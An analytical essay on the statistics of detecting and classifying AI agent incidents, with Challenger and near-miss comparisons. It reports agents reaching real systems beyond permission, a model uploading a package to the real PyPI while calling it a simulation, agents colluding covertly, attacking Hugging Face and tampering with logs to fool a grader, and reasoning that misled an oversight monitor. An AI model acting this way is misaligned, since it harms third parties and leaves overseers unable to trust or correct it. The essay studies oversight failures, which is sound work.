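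The bias can run the other way. An investigator who searches specifically for sabotage and lying may find most malign incidents and overlook many careless ones. Suppose the investigator detects 90 per cent of malign incidents and 45 per cent of benign ones. If half of all incidents were malign, the investigator would find four benign ones in a row only about 1 per cent of the time, and the upper bound on the malign share would fall to 36 per cent. Four benign incidents are therefore much better evidence if they come from a search that was good at finding malign ones.

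### How Anthropic searched its records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began its own review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It identified three incidents the next day. Without OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted the review, these incidents might have gone unrecorded for much longer.

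Anthropic wanted to publish soon and had too many transcripts for people to read quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found the Opus 4.6 incident in it. The incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

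This miss shows a weakness in the formula 3/(nd), which assumes that a search misses each incident independently. The first search missed a whole set of transcripts, so if that set had contained ten incidents, it would have missed all ten. Checking whether a search covers every group of transcripts can therefore matter more than improving its accuracy within the groups it already covers.

Anthropic then widened its search to the 481 million transcripts of the September scan. The scan could find an incident only if an automated check flagged signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model then recognised the incident on review. If the check flagged 95 per cent of incidents and the model recognised 90 per cent of those, the scan would detect about 86 per cent overall.

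Those rates could be realistic for incidents like the four already known, but they are less plausible for other kinds. A model that sabotaged code inside a closed environment, or lied to a user about its work, might leave no web address for the first stage to find. The scan found nothing else of similar or worse severity, but this is therefore mainly evidence about incidents involving the internet. The second stage also used one Claude model to judge the work of others, and it might share their blind spots.

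### Planted test cases

Companies can measure d by planting known incidents. Airport security services similarly send staff through checkpoints with fake weapons. An AI company could mix 100 transcripts of realistic incidents into several million ordinary ones and run its usual search. If the search found 70 of them, d would be about 70 per cent, and finding seven real incidents would suggest about ten in total.

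Small tests leave a lot of room for error. If a search finds all 20 planted cases, the 95 per cent lower bound on d is 86 per cent, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate by only about a sixth. If it finds one of the 20, the best estimate of d is 5 per cent, but the lower bound is 0.26 per cent, which multiplies the upper bound on the failure rate by almost 400. Each of the two bounds can be wrong one time in twenty, so the combined result holds at least 90 per cent of the time.

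Anthropic's second scan found all four known incidents again, but these were not a fair set of test cases. The company already knew about all of them when it widened the search, and they all came from exercises built by the same firm. If the set had been fair, the 95 per cent lower bound on d would be 47 per cent. Anthropic also tried one of its offline monitors on its incident transcripts and concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 package case, the most serious of them.

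Planted cases are useful only if they resemble the incidents that nobody has found. This is hardest for malign incidents, since a company may have no real examples to copy. It could train a model to misbehave and plant its transcripts. Anthropic already has a model that might serve, which it trained on 80 faulty environments that rewarded cheating. In simulated tests, the model attacked outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. A search that missed this model's transcripts would clearly be inadequate, but even one that found them might still miss a model that was better at hiding.

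### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed incidents without any planted cases. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a later catch are marked, then probably about half the fish in the lake are marked.

Two reviewers can do the same with incidents by searching the same transcripts separately. Suppose the first finds eight incidents and the second finds six, with four in common. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's eight, so seems to find about half of all incidents. The second reviewer's six incidents are then about half of the total, which suggests 12 in all. The general formula is

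total = (first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count) / number in common

or 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The reviewers have found ten different incidents between them, so about two are still missing.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the reviewers had only three incidents in common, the estimated total would rise to 16. Even if there were 26 incidents in total, reviewers who found eight and six would have at least four in common about 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent upper bound on the total is therefore 26, which would leave 16 undiscovered.

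The calculation also assumes that an incident found by one reviewer is no easier for the other to find than the rest. Suppose the transcripts contain another 20 incidents in which the model hid its actions too well for either reviewer to notice. The reviewers still find eight and six, with four in common, and estimate 12 incidents when the true total is 32.

The estimate is too low even if both reviewers find a few of the hidden incidents. For example, there might be 12 open incidents, which the reviewers find at the same rates as before, and 40 hidden ones, of which each reviewer finds a random 10 per cent. On average, the first reviewer will find 12 incidents and the second will find ten, with about 4.4 in common. The formula then gives about 27 incidents, roughly half the true total of 52. A third reviewer can help statisticians detect and correct some of this dependence, but adding reviewers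 can't reveal a kind of incident that all of them miss.

The formula will also give far too high a total if the reviewers divide the transcripts between them, because they will then have few or no incidents in common. The reviewers have to agree on what counts as one incident, too. If one reviewer records the four Opus 4.7 runs as four incidents and another records them as one, their records will not match.

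One of Anthropic's two searches found three incidents, and the other found the same three plus a fourth. The capture-recapture formula requires independent searches, and these weren't independent. Both looked for internet access, and the company knew about all four incidents before the second scan. The formula's estimate of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents in total is therefore weak evidence that none were missed. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. An outside search would be most informative if the searchers used a different method and did not know what Anthropic had found.

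### How METR chose its 44 incidents

The public mostly learns about incidents from published collections, whose compilers filter the incidents further. METR drew its catalogue of 44 incidents from three sources.

| Source | Incidents | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 | The most interesting cases from a quick, informal review |
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for them, and METR kept every case described in enough detail |
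| AI companies, anonymously | 2 | The companies chose to share them |

METR had judged more than 100 solutions from its own tests to be cheating, so most of them are not among the 44 incidents in its catalogue. The catalogue also leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Dividing the 44 incidents by a number of runs would give a meaningless rate, because the count depends on what METR found interesting.

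Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google or Meta. A company that publishes fewer details will supply fewer incidents, so this doesn't show that Google's and Meta's agents behave better. Comparing companies by their number of public incidents would penalise the ones that disclose most.

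In five of the catalogue's 44 cases, an agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR (2026) counts erasing evidence as a form of deception, but no agent in the catalogue effectively erased its logs or disabled a monitor. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. But an agent that succeeded in erasing its logs would have been unlikely to enter the catalogue, which could also explain why it contains no such case. METR acknowledges that companies could have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

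### Redaction and the right to leave

METR compiled the catalogue for a wider assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to internal models and private information but had no right to approve the final report. METR discloses in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that any company could withdraw without public notice before it had approved the use of its private information. If companies with worse findings were more likely to withdraw, the ones that stayed would look better than the industry as a whole, and readers would have no way to know.

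The companies could also redact or anonymise private information. METR committed to mentioning redactions explicitly only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it stated that no important information was missing except where the report noted it. It lost some details that supported its main claims. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR depends on good relations with the companies it examines, and it says this influenced its decisions.

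In July, Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the package incident but held back the others to protect the organisations that its models had attacked. Whatever the reason for withholding transcripts, outside readers who can't see them have to rely on the company's account of which runs were incidents and how hard it looked for more.

Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra thinks AI companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify. If evaluators published their evidence and methods, outside scientists could form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which described its methods in an appendix, omitted the prompts and code. For a search of transcripts, the most useful disclosure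 would be the results of a test with planted cases, because outsiders could use them to estimate d without seeing confidential transcripts.

### Public databases and incentives to report

The non-profit that runs the AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and encourages people to submit doubtful cases. Its editors decide what to include. Examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person. These incidents had visible victims, but if an agent secretly weakened a company's code, the people harmed might not know there was anything to report.

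One editor, Daniel Atherton, is credited with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors, so the database depends heavily on what one person finds. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 109 new entries between February and April 2026 but notes that some describe events from other periods. Monthly counts of new entries are therefore a poor measure of how many incidents occurred that month.

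The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI and uses AI to summarise and label them. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, concerns an unreleased model that Anthropic discussed in a risk report. The monitor's AI labelled it a "hazard" because the model could plausibly cause harm but had not yet done so. A record built from news coverage can include a company's warning about future harm but miss an actual incident that no journalist heard about. Combining several databases doesn't solve this problem, because they often rely on the same news stories and company announcements.

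Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, find that independent databases lack industry support and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. They compare AI with nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the nine have reporting systems besides independent databases.

A regulator may want to punish a company for causing harm, but a company that expects a fine has less reason to report voluntarily. American aviation separates punishment from the collection of reports. Pilots and others can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can keep reporters anonymous. Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They add that a regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad.

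By November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that had adopted mandatory reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. These rules can make a company more likely to disclose what it knows, but they do much less about the earlier filters, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A rule that punished only failures to report known incidents could even discourage a company from looking for incidents.

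### Disasters that leave no observers

Historical records leave out any disaster that would have killed everyone who could record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that these records therefore understate the risk of human extinction. The "shadow" is the set of missing disasters, and "anthropic" comes from the Greek word for human being, not from the AI company.

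Their simplest example is a supervolcano. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 200 planets like Earth, 100 have an eruption, and people survive on ten of those and on all 100 planets without one. Only ten of the 110 planets that still have observers have an eruption in their past, which is one in 11, while the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

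The deadlier the event, the larger this gap becomes. If nobody could survive the event, every surviving planet would have a clean history, however common the event was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should place no confidence in estimates of such risks based only on past frequency. They apply this to the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees's argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays, some with far more energy than any collider could produce. According to Ćirković and colleagues, this survival should not reassure us, since nobody could have observed anything else.

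They think the problem mainly affects hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from evidence on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Evidence from beyond Earth can avoid it. For instance, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from the surrounding stars. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom similarly used the ages of planets. If events that sterilise whole regions of space were common, observers would usually live on planets that formed early. Earth formed relatively late, which suggests that such events are rare.

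Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is a fair guide. Survivors will tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, as Ćirković and colleagues argue, but long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, because life would probably have ended if they were common. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out.

We can check this with a record of 11 periods and one eruption, where life again has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. We compare two hypotheses, that eruptions happen in half of all periods and that they happen in one period in 11. Life is about 281 times as likely to last through all 11 periods under the lower rate. Among histories in which life lasts, the higher rate is about 3.9 times as likely to produce exactly one eruption. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives a factor of 72 in favour of the lower rate.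 We would get the same factor from 11 ordinary coin tosses that came up heads once.

Thomas makes the same point with an imaginary observer on Mars, who would exist whatever happened on Earth and so could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out life there. If the Martian and a human both know Earth's history, they have the same evidence about eruptions and should reach the same estimate, even though the human could not have survived to observe such an eruption. An earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, tobycrisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), replaces survival with the colour of the sky. Observers under a blue sky could have an unusually quiet history for the same statistical reason, but the colour adds nothing to what the history already shows about the risk.

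Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute one step, because a disaster changes how many people ever live, and they think that finding oneself to be a particular person is evidence about how many people there are. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rule that people should match their confidence to known chances, without making it depend on such puzzles. That seems the better starting point, since otherwise even a coin toss could need special treatment if its result affected the size of the future population.

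If Thomas is right, an undetected AI incident is a more troublesome gap in the record than extinction. Thomas describes a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, so her catch is little or no evidence of how many small ones are in the pond. A monitor that can't detect hidden misbehaviour is like this net, because its log would look equally clean whether or not a model had hidden something. An extinction would have left no one to read the log, so people who are still here can rule it out. They can't rule out a hidden incident that way, so they have to correct for d.

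## How reliable is the judgment that an incident was benign?

Investigators have to judge why each recorded incident happened. The calculations about the malign share assumed that they always judge correctly, but Anthropic revised its first explanation of its own incidents after about six weeks.

### From July to September

In July, Anthropic thought the three incidents it then knew of were mainly operational failures, because the models' written reasoning mostly treated the real systems they found as parts of the exercise. On this reading, the models made an understandable mistake after being told they had no internet access.

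In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they said they believed. It had rushed its first analysis to disclose the incidents quickly. By September it had read the models' reasoning more closely, asked them follow-up questions, rerun them with edited evidence and examined their internal activity, and it now found biased reasoning and recklessness.

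The incidents still counted as benign, but that judgment relies on the same methods, so the argument from benign cases also depends on how reliable those methods are.

### Reading the model's reasoning

These models write out their reasoning between actions. Mythos 5 wrote early on that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". It then wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but that it was probably in a simulation. Someone who took this at face value would conclude that the model had simply mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

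To test this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent during the incident. For the internal research model, the figures were 66 per cent when the evidence was shown on its own and 31 per cent while the model was deciding whether the internet was real.

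The models could therefore recognise the evidence. However, the separate copies hadn't seen the instruction that there was no internet access, and a reasonable person who had been told this might also interpret ambiguous signs differently. The gap alone can't show whether the models were biased or trusted their instructions too much.

### Asking follow-up questions

Investigators can also cut off a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question from a human and see how the model answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88 per cent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400, even though signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

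Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when Anthropic described a question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. This counts against the finding that the model concealed nothing, because it suggests the model kept some doubts from its overseers. But the effect was not large, and it appeared in answers to questions that nobody asked during the incident.

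When the model admitted some chance of harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

The wording of a question can change the apparent cause of an incident. In 75 per cent of its answers, Opus 4.7 stated that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When investigators then asked who had authorised it, and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, every answer acknowledged that the model had no permission. An investigator who asked only the first question would probably have concluded that the model sincerely believed it had permission, but the follow-up answers suggest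 that it had hardly thought about the matter.

### Rerunning the model with edited evidence

Investigators can rerun a model with edited evidence and see what it does, so they don't have to rely on its own account of its motives. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the package plan. With clearer evidence of a real system, the model said its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. But it went on to act outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns either way.

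This is the best evidence against the July reading. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real, it should have become more cautious as it grew less sure of that. Telling it outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of reruns it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

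Part of the explanation may be that Mythos 5 tends to continue whatever it has been doing. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. A model with this tendency can look determined without having a hidden aim.

Reruns also weakened the most reassuring evidence in the July report. The internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped its attack, but in most reruns it continued. Recognising that the situation was real did affect its behaviour. The model never stopped when investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. It always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, but it rarely reached that conclusion by itself.

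The reruns also provide some evidence that this model was not looking for an excuse to attack strangers. When investigators gave it a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Reruns have their own weaknesses. They usually start partway through a transcript, so the model may simply continue the bad behaviour already there. In longer reruns, another Claude model has to invent the outside systems' responses.

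### Looking inside the model

Researchers use interpretability tools to look for signs of what a model represents internally but doesn't write down. Anthropic used one tool that turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of explanation, and another that measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 points in the incident. At 44 of them (19 per cent), the explanations contained a sign that the environment was real. The word-based tool also found slightly more traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in these statements than in a comparison set, although the model hadn't written any such words.

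Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence because the tool that writes explanations sometimes makes things up. An explanation that sounds suspicious can also have an innocent reading. The tool described Mythos 5 as "building a justification for continuing", but this may only have been a summary of the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

Of the four methods, the company most trusts reading the model's reasoning and asking it questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the results. That is sensible if the model is confused, but these would be the easiest kinds of evidence for a deceptive model to manipulate.

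### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's account of its own incident changed even more. When it first disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and said they had gone to Hugging Face to find the solutions. This preliminary account didn't mention that the agents had worked together.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to exchange messages, which they used to cheat on the test together. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task, but they very rarely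 held back because of it. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

The motive had also looked simpler in the first account. Many agents believed their tasks were impossible and had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly thought an automated grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, this was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

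Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale tampering in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and the agents said they did this to fool the automated grader. It found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to mislead people. In its technical report, OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

The investigators' conclusions changed as they received more data. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, which covered over 90 per cent of the activity on the main message board. They then learned that some agents had succeeded in tampering with their records, a form of concealment the investigators would have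 missed if they had stopped after the second visit.

OpenAI's staff had also made a more serious misjudgment before the attack. On 27 June, an alert led them to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Two weeks later, during a new round of tests, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

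OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to four patterns of misalignment: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Because of the last pattern, investigators who agree on every fact could still classify the incident differently. Some agents put the group's work ahead of their own tasks, and even ran experiments that could make them fail. A strict investigator could call this an aim beyond the assigned task, count the tampering as concealment and record the incident as malign. A more lenient one could say that all the agents were trying to pass a test and hid things only from a grading program, and record it as benign.

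### What a benign verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio for a benign verdict depends on how often investigators clear each kind of incident:

likelihood ratio = (chance of a benign verdict if the cause was benign) / (chance of a benign verdict if the cause was malign)

Suppose investigators clear 95 per cent of benign incidents and 40 per cent of malign ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI incidents. A benign incident is then about 2.4 times as likely to be cleared as a malign one (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40). If 100 of 1,000 incidents are malign, the investigators will clear 855 of the 900 benign ones and 40 of the malign ones. About 4.5 per cent of the cleared incidents will be malign, compared with 10 per cent of all incidents.

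If four cleared incidents have separate causes and each has a 4.5 per cent chance of being malign, there is about a 17 per cent chance that at least one is malign. A series of benign verdicts can therefore easily include a mistake, even if each one is probably right.

Misjudgments also weaken the upper bound on the malign share. If the share is s, the chance that investigators judge a random incident benign is

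0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.40 × s

If s were 87 per cent, four benign verdicts in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time. The upper bound on s after four benign verdicts is therefore 87 per cent, compared with 53 per cent if investigators never made mistakes. The 87 per cent bound does not account for malign incidents that nobody detects.

### When investigators make the same mistake

We may instead want to know whether a single hidden aim was behind all four incidents. If the investigators' errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply, so four benign verdicts would be strong evidence against a hidden aim, with a combined ratio of (0.95/0.40)⁴, or about 32.

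But investigators who misunderstand one incident may misunderstand the others for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the hidden aim is of a kind they can't recognise, in which case they clear every incident it causes. Otherwise, they clear each malign incident with a probability of 25 per cent, independently. They still clear 40 per cent of malign incidents overall:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40

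The chance that they clear all four is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25⁴ = 0.203

With independent errors, that chance would have been only 2.6 per cent. The likelihood ratio for four verdicts is now 0.95⁴/0.203, or about 4. It could never rise above 5 however many incidents they cleared, because the chance that they would clear every malign one is always at least 20 per cent.

| Benign verdicts | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hidden aim, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
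|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.4 | 30% | 4.5% |
| Four, independent errors | 32 | 3% | 0.3% |
| Four, 20% chance of a shared blind spot | 4.0 | 20% | 2.7% |
| Four, same verdict every time | 2.4 | 30% | 4.5% |

In the last row, whatever leads the investigators to their first verdict also determines the other three, so the extra incidents add nothing.

Real investigations have several possible sources of shared error. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results of its experiments, and its staff couldn't check every classification. It also found that a model's reasoning can mislead an AI monitor. The offline monitor that would probably have missed the package incident flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. When investigators removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions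 and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

However, ignoring a model's reasoning isn't a general solution. The same monitor caught the internal research model's attack but would probably have missed it if the model hadn't noted the harm in its reasoning.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The AI analysts produced over a thousand pages and made several errors. One analyst missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

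The AI analysts could also be too charitable. One described how an agent submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR didn't catch the AI analysts lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Agreement between two copies of the same model is weak confirmation, because they probably share the same biases.

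### Can investigators be sure about a single case?

A defender of the benign verdict can reply that several unreliable methods may together settle one case. A doctor who gets the same diagnosis from a blood test, a scan and a biopsy can be confident about a patient without examining anyone else. If four methods each have a likelihood ratio of 2.4 and their errors are independent, their agreement on one incident has a ratio of about 32, the same as for four independently judged incidents.

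The Opus 4.7 incident supports this reply. In its reasoning, the model described its target as real but part of the exercise, and its answers to questions were mostly consistent with that. Reruns also support the reply. When Anthropic added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the system fell from about 69 to 23 per cent. The share in which it went beyond reading, for example by trying to change data or get around a login, fell from 21 to 2 per cent.

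A model that wanted to harm the company would have had little reason to obey the company's own notice. It might have obeyed an operator's note because the note showed that somebody was watching, but that is a less plausible reason for obeying a notice on the target's system. The evidence therefore fairly strongly suggests that the model carelessly assumed it had permission, rather than that it secretly wanted to attack. But the evidence doesn't show that the model took much care over permission, since it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5 per cent of reruns of key moments.

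Different methods share some sources of error. Reading a model's reasoning and asking it questions both depend on what the model can and will report. Reruns avoid that problem but still need a grader, which is often another AI model. Anthropic has most confidence in comparisons between versions of a rerun, because a grader that is equally strict with both affects both results. If it misses a third of attacks, for example, true rates of 60 and 20 per cent appear as 40 and 13 per cent, which is still a threefold difference. The comparison becomes unreliable if one version contains reasoning that sways the grader.

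The methods gave conflicting results for Mythos 5. The model wrote that it was in a simulation, but in reruns it behaved much the same whether or not the evidence supported that claim, and the interpretability results hinted at doubts it had not stated. Researchers at the company sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something and how much weight to give its own explanations. The July reading is hard to defend for this incident, but the evidence doesn't establish whether the model deceived itself or partly knew what it was doing.

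Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had fewer methods available. OpenAI had locked away the internal model that drove the attack, so METR couldn't question it or rerun it with different evidence. METR had to judge the model's motives mainly from what the agents had written and done, much of it summarised by another AI model.

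## Are harmless incidents reassuring or a warning?

Investigators who agree about why an incident happened can still disagree about what its mild outcome means. In the AISI case, a maintainer rejected the malicious code that Mythos 5 had tried to insert into a public project. One investigator could conclude that the safeguards worked, and another that only one person's attention prevented serious harm. Safety researchers call such an incident a near miss. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes the same ambiguity in aviation, where a collision that a pilot avoids is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can cope with it.

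### Barriers and luck

A near miss provides evidence about two quantities at once:

chance of disaster = chance of a dangerous situation × chance that it ends in disaster

Suppose a company thinks its model gets into dangerous situations in either one run in 100 or one in 10,000, and that each such situation has either a 10 or a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. It considers the two rates equally likely, and the two chances of disaster equally likely, so it estimates one disaster in about 660 runs overall. The model then does 100 runs and gets into one dangerous situation, which ends harmlessly.

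Because the near miss ended harmlessly, the company lowers its estimate of the chance that a dangerous situation ends in disaster from 30 to 24 per cent. But it has also learned that such situations do arise, so its expected rate for them nearly doubles. Its overall estimate therefore rises to one disaster in about 420 runs. If the company had already known how often dangerous situations arise, it would have learned only from the harmless ending, and would rightly have been a little reassured.

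How reassuring a harmless incident is depends on what prevented the harm. A climber whose rope stops a fall has tested the rope and can expect it to hold again, whereas one who falls without a rope and lands in a snowdrift was just lucky.

Many AI incidents involve both safeguards and luck. PyPI's security systems would probably catch another package like Mythos 5's, but luck determined which outside systems installed the first one before it was removed. The internal research model's decision to stop its attack was also mostly luck, since it usually continued the attack in reruns.

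### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had held a three-hour teleconference about the weather. The forecast for launch time was 31°F, just below freezing, and no shuttle had launched below 53°F. Some engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints.

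Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the introduction to a 1989 article in which the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley described the discussion. The participants looked at a graph of the seven earlier flights on which hot gas had damaged O-rings. The coldest flight had the most damage, but the warmest of the seven, at 75°F, had two damaged rings, more than the flights in between. The points formed a U shape, and the participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Cherry wonders whether they would have seen the trend if the warmest flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

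Some engineers wanted to wait for a temperature of at least 53°F. Morton Thiokol finally recommended launching because the temperature data were not conclusive, but the fax containing its recommendation also said that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seal.

The graph left out the 16 flights without damage because the people who prepared it thought those flights contained no information about temperature, but adding them changes the pattern in the graph.

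| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. This slightly overstates the evidence because we chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data, but the pattern is still clear.

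Dalal and colleagues estimated the trend with a logistic regression, which relates the odds of an event to a measured quantity. Each shuttle had six main O-rings in these joints. If p is the chance of damage to any one of them at a temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit, their estimate was

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 per cent. The probability that a given ring is damaged is about 5 per cent at 70°F, 26 per cent at 53°F and 82 per cent at 31°F. At 31°F, about five of the six rings would be damaged on average.

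Damage did not necessarily cause disaster, because each joint had a backup ring. Allowing for the backup, Dalal and colleagues estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight.

NASA had launched 24 shuttles without losing one. By the formula for a clean record, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of disaster was about 12 per cent, and that applied only to launches in similar weather. These successes therefore could not rule out a serious risk even on a warm day. Properly analysed, the record of minor damage pointed to a much greater risk in the cold.

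A catalogue of AI incidents has the same gap as the engineers' graph. In three of Anthropic's four cases, the model had lost its target or failed to get the flag from it. To find out how much that contributed, we would need to know how often models in the same position gave up or asked for help instead, but lists of incidents leave those runs out.

### How engineers came to accept the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that damage to the O-rings gradually came to seem acceptable, and that managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings at all. When it first did, in 1981, engineers investigated and decided that the rings had enough margin to be safe. Later flights also came back with damage, sometimes worse. Each time, the engineers analysed it and widened the range of damage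 they considered acceptable, mostly while following NASA's rules. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

Each safe return seemed to confirm the previous analysis, but the damage was evidence that engineers did not fully understand the joint. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

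OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice when they found the agents' message board, and they let the test continue. This was a single decision rather than years of drift, but an unexplained anomaly that had done no visible harm again seemed acceptable to them.

### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. Their ratings after a failure differed significantly, even though only chance separated the near miss from the failure.

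In a follow-up, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated rover whose wheels could fail. Everyone saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The results suggest that people felt safer without necessarily changing the probability of failure they gave, so their choices don't seem to have come from a sensible revision of that estimate.

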